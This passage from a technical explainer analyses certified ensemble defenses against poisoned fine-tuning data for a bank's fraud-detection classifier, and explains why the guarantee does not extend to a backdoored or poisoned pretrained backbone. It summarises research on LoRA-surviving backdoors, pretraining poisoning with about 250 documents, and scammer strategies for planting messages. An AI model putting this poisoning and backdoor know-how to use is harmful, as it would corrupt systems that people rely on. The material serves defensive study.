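Much of the extra time is wasted. For every adapter, vLLM launches enough blocks of work to cover the whole batch, 16 for 256 requests, even if the adapter serves one request and needs a single block. Li and colleagues wrote a component called GridTrim that launches only the blocks each adapter's requests need. With 128 adapters, it raised throughput by a factor of 2.33 on Llama and 2.44 on Mistral, without skipping any adapter computation. GridTrim is well suited to a voting ensemble, which sends every adapter the same small number of requests.

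Their second component, StepTrim, drops a request's adapter partway through the answer and lets the frozen model finish. It would be a poor fit for the bank because it changes the votes. It also uses validation data to choose when to drop each adapter. If the bank took that data from its fine-tuning messages, a planted message could influence voters outside its own shard.

The certificate also rules out some other shortcuts. Gabrielsson, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Compress then Serve*, fit one pair of shared matrices to a whole collection of adapters and keep only a small matrix for each. They served over 1,000 adapters at 80% of the throughput of a single adapter, 1.6 times faster than without compression. But every adapter helps determine the shared matrices, so one poisoned adapter could alter all the voters, and the certified radius would be zero. They found no information leaking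 between two adapters compressed together, but that test isn't enough for a worst-case proof.

In these throughput figures, a finished job is one request run with one adapter. The ensemble needs *k* such jobs for each answer, so even if a server handled different adapters with no overhead, a vote would take *k* times as much compute as a single reply.

### Memory for adapters and prompts

The adapters take little storage because a server keeps one copy of the base model and adds only the adapters (*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, 2026). Suppose the bank adapts two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers, at rank 8. Each adapter then has 4.2 million entries and takes 8.4 megabytes at two bytes per entry. Fifty adapters add about 0.4 gigabytes to a 16-gigabyte model.

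The prompt takes up far more memory. While processing it, a language model stores numbers for every token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the text again for each new token. Standard adapters change these numbers, so each adapter keeps its own full-sized cache, as *ForkKV* (2026) points out. *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* (Rajput, 2026) measured the cache of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, at 80 megabytes for 700 tokens and 940 megabytes for 8,192.

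| Stored for one message | 50 voters | 500 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters, as above | 0.4 GB | 4.2 GB |
| Caches for a 700-token prompt | 4 GB | 40 GB |
| Caches for an 8,192-token prompt | 47 GB | 470 GB |

The H100 in the LoRazor tests has 80 gigabytes of memory, so long prompts would overwhelm it well before 500 voters.

Rajput runs the prompt through the base model once and gives every adapter the resulting cache. With an 8,192-token prompt, each adapter's time to first token fell from 486 milliseconds to 30, plus one shared pass of 417 milliseconds. Fifty voters running in turn would need about 2 seconds instead of 24 to produce their first tokens. On school mathematics problems, accuracy dropped from 54.4% to 49.8% with one training seed, but by only 0.8 points with another. The program still copied the cache for each adapter, so it saved little memory.

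This sharing preserves the certificate because the cache depends only on the prompt and the frozen model. In *LRAgent* (2026), the first adapter to read a text instead stores a cache for the others. If the bank's voters did this, an attacker could poison that first adapter and influence all 50 votes.

A defender can avoid the loss of accuracy from mismatched caches by training the adapters to share a cache. An activated LoRA adapter changes how the model processes only the tokens after a fixed activation phrase, so it can reuse the bare model's cache for everything before that phrase unchanged. In *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) built this into vLLM and generated 16-token answers up to 58 times faster than with standard adapters.

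Activated adapters could greatly reduce the number of tokens processed in a vote. With 50 voters, a 2,000-token prompt, a 5-token activation phrase and a 20-token answer, standard adapters would process 50 × 2,020 = 101,000 tokens. Activated ones would process 2,000 + 50 × 25 = 3,250, about 31 times fewer. However, they need a higher rank than standard adapters and do slightly worse on complex tasks, and no published experiment appears to have tried them as voters.

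### Waiting for every vote

When the ensemble votes on each token, it can't start the next token until the slowest voter finishes. If each of 500 voters were independently slow on 1% of tokens, at least one would be slow on about 99% of them. On a single processor, the ensemble would have to hold every voter's cache in memory or reprocess the prompt for every token.

Voting on five-token phrases instead of single tokens cuts the number of voting rounds for a 20-token reply from 20 to 4. The voters still generate the same number of tokens, so this reduces waiting time but not computation.

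Certifying that the ensemble can't produce a particular harmful sentence takes extra computation, because the defender has to prompt every voter at each token of that sentence. For 20 voters and a 25-token sentence, that is 500 prompts. Prompting once per five-token phrase instead reduces this to 100, and most of that reduction carries over to running time if the voters spend most of their time reading the prompt.

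Ghitu and Wicker report that voting on phrases did not reduce the compute needed for their stability tests, because each voter wrote its answer once and they stored the results. If the token-by-token votes also came from those stored answers, the tests avoided the waiting that a deployed ensemble would face, but lost the benefit of having all the voters continue the same text. For example, a voter that has written "We have" can't sensibly choose the word that follows "Your payment".

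The bank can avoid most of the waiting when the answer is a choice from a list. If it gives each tool a one-token code, the adapters process the prompt and vote only once.

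## What the guarantee covers and why it stops at the fine-tuning data

A vote over probes or adapters gives the bank a proof against planted fine-tuning messages and none against planted pretraining data. A formula for a single vote makes the reason clear. Write *B* for the frozen backbone and *Sᵢ* for shard number *i*. Voter *i*'s answer to an input *x* is

voteᵢ(*x*) = *f*(*B*, *Sᵢ*, *i*, *x*),

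where *f* stands for the whole procedure of training a voter and running it, and *i* also sets the random seed.

If the scammer plants one fine-tuning message, he changes one *Sᵢ* and so at most one vote, but one planted pretraining document can change *B*, which is used to compute all 50 votes.

Suppose that one change to the data can alter at most *m* votes, and write *R* for the radius that DPA's formula gives. Then *r* changes alter at most *rm* votes, and the prediction holds as long as *rm* ≤ *R*. The certified radius is therefore

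⌊*R* / *m*⌋.

For fine-tuning messages, *m* is 1 and the radius is *R*. For pretraining documents, *m* is the number of voters, *k*. Since *R* is never more than *k*/2, the radius is always zero, even when the voters are unanimous. Most single documents would have no effect that the bank could notice, but the vote count can't rule out that one would flip the answer.

The guarantee assumes a fixed backbone *B*. For any such *B*, up to *R* insertions and deletions in the fine-tuning data cannot change the prediction. This holds even if an attacker has put a backdoor in *B*, and the certificate then applies to the attacker's answer. If the scammer's odd phrase made all 50 voters answer "legitimate", the bank would see a wrong answer with a certified radius of 24.

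### Keeping the backbone independent of the fine-tuning data

SS-DPA deliberately drops this premise. It trains its backbone on the same images as its voters, so Levine and Feizi certify it against label flips only.

The bank could invalidate the guarantee by accident. Suppose its engineers try five public backbones on the 10,000 messages and keep the most accurate. *B* then depends on every message, and if two backbones are nearly tied, a single planted message can change which one all 50 voters use. The engineers should choose the backbone from published results, or test on a small set of messages that the bank's own staff wrote and labelled.

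The forum is a harder case because it is public, so companies that collect web pages for pretraining can copy it too. Suppose the scammer posts his messages in March, a model provider copies the forum in April, and the bank collects its training data in May. The same posts are in both the pretraining data and the bank's data. A radius of 12 still limits what 12 posts can do through the shards, but not what they can do through the backbone. To rule out that second effect, the bank would need a backbone whose pretraining data was collected before the posts appeared.

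### Steps that use every shard

Many ordinary steps in a training pipeline use all of the data, and any of them can let one message affect all 50 voters. Choosing the heads' settings on all 10,000 messages can do this, and so could the rescaling error that Levine and Feizi corrected. They call the error minor, and its effect on accuracy probably was, but it would have invalidated the proof.

Engineers often standardise each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose a feature has average 0 and standard deviation 1 over the bank's 10,000 messages, and one planted message has the value 1,000,000. The average moves to about 100 and the standard deviation to about 10,000. Two clean messages that differed by 2 now differ by 0.0002, and none of the 50 penalised linear heads can make use of the feature any longer. Real backbones rarely produce such extreme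 values, but the guarantee has to hold for any message. The bank can avoid this by calculating the constants separately for each shard, or by scaling each message's features to length 1, which uses only that message.

Removing exact copies doesn't weaken the guarantee, because a content hash sends them all to the same shard, but removing near-copies can. Suppose the rule drops any message that closely resembles one already kept, and it would normally keep 30 honest complaints that share a template, each in a different shard. If the scammer wrote one message that resembles all 30 and arranged for it to come first, the rule would delete the honest ones and change up to 31 shards.

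If a cleaning step lets one planted message change at most *c* messages in the cleaned data, the bank can still use the certificate by dividing its radius by *c* and rounding down. A radius of 12 becomes 3 when *c* = 4 and zero when *c* = 31. Deduplicating within each shard after the split avoids this reduction.

| Step | How one planted message reaches every voter | Safe version |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | It sits in the shared test set that decides when every voter stops training | Train for a fixed number of steps, or hold out part of each shard |
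| Removing outliers | It moves the average from which the rule measures every message's distance | Judge each message alone, by a fixed rule |
| Weighting the voters by accuracy | It changes the measured accuracy of all the voters | Give every voter one vote |

The bank could also do some of these steps with a small set of messages that it trusts completely. The proof then treats that set as fixed, like the backbone, and gives no protection if someone has tampered with it.

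### Keeping the other messages where they are

The shard a message goes to must not depend on any other message. This rules out assigning messages by their position in the file. Against the scammer, it also rules out Levine and Feizi's method of assigning them by sorted order, which is safe only when the attacker just flips labels.

Setting the number of shards from the size of the dataset can cause the same failure. Suppose the engineers divide the number of messages by 200 and round down. With 10,199 messages they get 50 shards. One more message makes 51, and about 98% of the messages change shards, because a hash rarely leaves the same remainder when divided by 51 as when divided by 50. The bank has to fix the number of shards before it collects the data, or at least without regard to the exact message count.

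Under this rule, the bank could hash the name of the contractor who labelled a message instead of the text. All of one contractor's messages would then go to the same shard, so a radius of 12 would cover 12 dishonest contractors, however many messages each of them labelled. The shards would be less even in size, and the scheme is useless against a scammer who can open new accounts.

### Training the same voter twice

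DPA needs the same shard always to produce the same voter, but rounding on graphics processors can break this even with a fixed random seed. In standard double precision, (1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) gives 1, so the result depends on the order in which the processor adds the numbers. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) adds that deep-learning software introduces other variation, such as by choosing automatically between algorithms, and cites a finding that changing one bit in the starting weights can produce a vastly different trained model.

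*Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that training a graph neural network 1,000 times on one machine, with no deliberate randomness between runs, produced 1,000 different sets of weights. The models had similar losses, so a check of their overall quality would not have revealed the differences.

Non-determinism in training can affect accuracy nearly as much as changing the seed. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) trained image networks with the same starting weights and the same order of training data. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.02, compared with 0.027 when they also varied the seeds.

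*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that software settings can now make results repeatable within one type of processor but not between types such as Nvidia's V100 and H100, where trained models can have similar accuracy yet make very different predictions. *EigenAI* (2026), a paper on verifiable inference, notes that the settings in PyTorch and TensorFlow cover only some operations.

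Let *ωᵢ* be the random rounding effects in voter *i*'s training run, so that its vote is *f*(*B*, *Sᵢ*, *ωᵢ*, *x*). If *ωᵢ* doesn't depend on the other shards, the proof works for any fixed values of the *ωᵢ*. The bank's answer is then the one that clean data would have produced with the same rounding, so an attacker gains nothing from the randomness itself.

The condition on *ωᵢ* can fail if the bank trains several voters together, because a long planted message in one shard could then change the rounding in the others. It's hard to see how a scammer could exploit this, but a proof can't rule it out. The bank should therefore use the deterministic settings or train the voters one at a time.

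An auditor who retrains the voters on a newer processor may get different votes. If three of the 34 voters for fraud change to "legitimate", the vote becomes 31 to 13 and the radius falls from 12 to 9. Both radii are correct, each for its own set of voters. The bank should store the voters it deploys and compute every radius from those, and the auditor should check the stored voters instead of training new ones. If the bank wants a claim about a typical run, it needs the statistical certificate of bagging, which allows random training.

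Ridge heads that the bank fits on an ordinary processor avoid most of the difficulty.

### Data that already contain the poison

The radius remains valid even if the scammer's messages are already in the data, and Ghitu and Wicker make the same point about their own method. But a large radius is not evidence that the data is clean. Suppose the scammer knows the hash and plants one message in each of 40 shards, which makes those 40 voters classify his scam as "legitimate". The other ten voters still label it fraud. "Legitimate" wins by 40 to 10, and the formula gives a radius of ⌊(40 − 10 − 1) / 2⌋ = 14. The prediction is guaranteed to stay the same for every dataset within 14 changes of the one the bank has, but the clean dataset is 40 changes away.

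The bank therefore needs an upper bound on the number of planted messages from a source other than the votes, such as its records of where the messages came from. If it took only ten messages from the forum, any prediction with a radius of at least ten is the same as it would have been without the forum's messages. If it took 3,000, no vote of 50 can give this assurance.

The validity guarantee for generated text is less useful here. It guarantees that an attacker with a given budget can't make the assistant choose "release". If the data is already poisoned, the bank can see whether the assistant chose "release", and the certificate adds only that a few more changes wouldn't make it do so. The bank needs the stability radius to learn whether the poison changed the current answer.

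### Messages that contain a trigger

Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors as a threat that remains open, while Wang and Feizi hold that the vote covers any trigger that wouldn't work without poisoned data. The two statements seem to conflict, but they concern different things.

The radius for a message containing the odd phrase is computed from the votes on that exact message, so Ghitu and Wicker's method covers such messages, as DPA does. In their threat model, triggers may arise from poisoned training data but give the attacker no additional power.

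A certificate for a message without a trigger phrase gives no information about the same message with the phrase added. Researchers usually measure certified accuracy on ordinary test inputs, so the figure doesn't show how well the ensemble would do on inputs with a trigger, and nobody can test every possible trigger.

An attacker can also use the phrase to sway the voters directly. Suppose clean voters label a scam message "fraud" by 34 votes to 10, with 6 for "needs review". Adding official-sounding wording confuses even these voters, and the vote narrows to 24 against 20.

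| Message | Fraud | Legitimate | Needs review | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added wording | 34 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| With the added wording | 24 | 20 | 6 | 2 |

Three planted messages are now enough to change the answer. The certificate is still correct, because the bank sees a radius of 2 on the message it received, but it now covers only 2 planted messages instead of 12. If the wording had fooled a majority of clean voters by itself, the scammer would not have needed any poison. Choosing the wording is a test-time attack, and no certificate about training data limits it. Ghitu and Wicker leave open what happens when an attacker combines poisoning with a test-time attack.

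Wang and Feizi's condition also fails if someone planted the trigger phrase in the backbone during pretraining, because the phrase then works even if every fine-tuning message is clean. The claim about triggers therefore depends on the assumption that the backbone is clean, like the rest of the guarantee.

### How a backdoor in the backbone reaches the voters

Voting corrects errors that differ from one voter to the next. A flaw in a shared backbone tends to cause the same error in every voter, and experiments on images and text show that such flaws reliably pass to the parts trained on top.

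*BadEncoder* (2021) tested this on image backbones. The backdoored backbone gives any image with the trigger nearly the same features as a picture of the attacker's chosen class. In one test, a classifier trained on such a backbone put 99.73% of the triggered images in that class, compared with 10.38% for a classifier on a clean backbone. No linear head can be expected to prevent this, because its only input is the features. If it recognises the chosen class, it will give the triggered images the same label. Fifty heads trained on fifty clean shards would all vote for the attacker's class.

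Checking accuracy on ordinary images would not have exposed the backdoor. *Big Security Issues of Big Foundation Models* (Gong, 2023) gives accuracies for three tasks, and in each, classifiers on the backdoored backbone were at least as accurate as those on the clean one.

| Task | Clean backbone | Backdoored backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 81.84% | 82.27% |
| House numbers | 58.50% | 69.32% |
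| Common objects (STL-10) | 76.14% | 76.18% |

Of two detection tools that Gong reports, one couldn't detect the backdoored backbone and the other did little better than guessing.

An attacker who can't alter the model file can still poison the data used to pretrain the model. In another experiment that Gong describes, attackers poisoned 1% of the unlabelled pretraining images so that classifiers later built on the model would mislabel one particular picture. The attack succeeded in 80%, 90% and 50% of trials on three tasks, and accuracy on other pictures fell by less than two points.

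Backdoors in language models can also survive adapter training. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) started with models that already contained a backdoor and trained LoRA adapters on entirely clean data. In all 18 combinations of three models, three tasks and two triggers, the backdoor still worked on 84% to 100% of triggered inputs. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed high.

Full fine-tuning, which can overwrite the pretrained weights, removed some of the backdoors. The table shows how often the backdoor still worked on triggered inputs when the trigger was a single rare word. RoRA is Luong and Chen's modified adapter.

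| Model | Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA adapter | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Film reviews | 77.6% | 99.7% | 7.5% |
| RoBERTa | Film reviews | 13.8% | 99.7% | 6.5% |
| LLaMA | Film reviews | 33.7% | 100% | 2.3% |
| BERT | Grammar | 99.6% | 100% | 4.9% |
| RoBERTa | Grammar | 99.9% | 100% | 5.7% |
| LLaMA | Grammar | 100% | 100% | 30.2% |

They explain the failure by the size of the adapter's changes. The largest singular value of a matrix is the most that it can stretch an input, and for a LoRA update it was far below that of the pretrained weights. For a simplified linear model, they prove that the correct label beats the backdoor's label once the scale of the adapter exceeds

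(*ρ*_bd / *ρ*_eff) × (*σ*_pre / *σ*_Δ).

Here *σ*_pre and *σ*_Δ are the largest singular values of the pretrained weights and of the update. *ρ*_bd measures the strength of the backdoor, and *ρ*_eff measures how far the update favours the correct label over any effect of the trigger. If *σ*_pre is 50 times *σ*_Δ and *ρ*_bd equals *ρ*_eff, the adapter needs a scale above 50. Scaling up an ordinary adapter suppressed the backdoor in the paper's tests, but very large scales also reduced accuracy on clean inputs.

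RoRA makes the update stronger and steers it away from the main directions of the pretrained weights. The bank could use it without losing its certificate, because each step depends only on the backbone and the voter's own shard. RoRA is not a certified defense, though. With a whole sentence as the trigger, the backdoor in the grammar task still worked on 60% of triggered inputs for BERT and 75% for RoBERTa. Luong and Chen note that they have not tested very large models.

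These experiments trained single adapters on a full clean dataset. A voter trained on one fiftieth of the data has even less clean data to overwrite a backdoor, so an ensemble would probably preserve the backdoor at least as well.

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) found an exception in models like CLIP. With 0.01% of the image-caption pairs poisoned, the backdoor worked on half of the attempts against the zero-shot classifier, but in some cases a linear probe on the same backbone was not vulnerable. The paper leaves the reason to future work. Heads trained on clean labels may sometimes escape a backdoor, but the *BadEncoder* result shows that the bank can't rely on it. The exception also weakens the case for falling back on the zero-shot model when fine-tuning data looks risky, since its predictions depend entirely on the backbone.

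### How many pretraining documents an attacker needs

The clean-backbone assumption would be safer if poisoning a large model required a large share of its training data. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each, in what they describe as the largest pretraining poisoning experiments so far. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

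The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents on models of every size, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. It did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

An attacker could probably place far more than that. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) estimates that tampering with Wikipedia alone could poison up to 0.27% of a pretraining dataset. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, the size of Souly and colleagues' largest, that would be about 700 million tokens, or roughly 400,000 of their poisoned documents. According to the same paper, filters might catch gibberish, but attacks that plant false beliefs would probably get past most of them.

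Making a model write gibberish is easier than making it pass one scammer's messages as legitimate, and Souly and colleagues say that harder behaviours may need more data. They also did not test whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, continued pretraining on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

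The bank does no such further training on a frozen backbone. Linear probes never change the backbone's weights, and Luong and Chen's results suggest that adapters change the model too little to weaken a backdoor from pretraining. Freezing therefore gives the bank a guarantee about its own data, but the bank loses one process that might have weakened such a backdoor.

### Relying on a trusted provider

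The usual reply is that the backbone comes from a reputable company. This reply covers several risks that the bank should separate.

The company's reputation is reasonable assurance that it didn't plant a backdoor itself, and the bank can check that nobody altered the file in transit by comparing its cryptographic hash with the one the company publishes. Neither protects against poisoned web pages, because an honest company can train on them without knowing, and 250 documents among billions are hard to find by inspection.

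On this route, the scammer has to place his documents before the company collects its data, long before he knows which model the bank will choose. He also needs some idea of the bank's task to make his phrase mean "legitimate" to the bank's classifier. Luong and Chen's attacker, for example, has no access to the bank's data but knows enough about the task to practise on a similar dataset. Posting on a complaints forum, which the certificate covers, is much easier and is the more likely attack for an ordinary scammer.

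A better-funded attacker would have more reason to target the pretrained model itself. Gong calls an insecure foundation model a "single point of failure" because one backdoor reaches every application built on it. A popular backbone is well tested, but its popularity also makes it a more valuable target.

The bank would face this risk with any pretrained model, with or without voting. The ensemble adds protection against planted fine-tuning data that a single adapter trained on all the messages lacks, and it is no more vulnerable to a bad backbone. It may keep backdoors that full fine-tuning on clean data would have partly erased, though in several of Luong and Chen's tests full fine-tuning erased almost nothing.

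### Extending the proof to pretraining data

To certify predictions against poisoned pretraining data, the bank would need a separate backbone *Bᵢ* for each voter, trained on its own shard of that data. Voter *i* would then be *f*(*Bᵢ*, *Sᵢ*, *i*, *x*), and one planted document could change only one backbone and one vote.

With this approach, the bank would again have to store 50 complete models and run all 50 for every message, which freezing had avoided. The models would also be much worse. To certify against the 250 poisoned documents that were enough for an attack in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the bank would need a unanimous vote of at least 500 models. Splitting 260 billion tokens 500 ways leaves 520 million for each. Those experiments used about 20 tokens per weight, and at that ratio 520 million tokens are enough to train a model with 26 million weights, 500 times smaller than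 a model trained on all the tokens. Gong reports a similar trade-off for image backbones, where bagging worked against poisoned pretraining data but made the backbone less useful.

A less demanding partial measure is to divide the voters among a few backbones from different companies. Suppose the bank uses five backbones with ten voters each. An attacker who compromises one backbone controls at most ten votes and can shrink the winner's lead by at most 20. The remaining lead must still cover two votes for every planted fine-tuning message.

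| Lead of "fraud" over its closest rival | Planted messages covered, no bad backbone | One bad backbone | Two bad backbones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12 | 2 | none, and the prediction can change |
| 40 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 50 | 25 | 15 | 5 |

Voting over linear probes on five pretrained models takes five forward passes per message instead of one, and about 80 gigabytes of storage if each model has 8 billion weights.

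The certificate would hold up to a certain number of compromised backbones, so it would protect the bank against a tampered file or one dishonest company. It would do much less against poisoned web pages, because companies collect much of the same public text, and Wikipedia is in many of their datasets. The same 250 documents could be in the pretraining data of all five backbones, so the certified radius for pretraining documents would still be zero.
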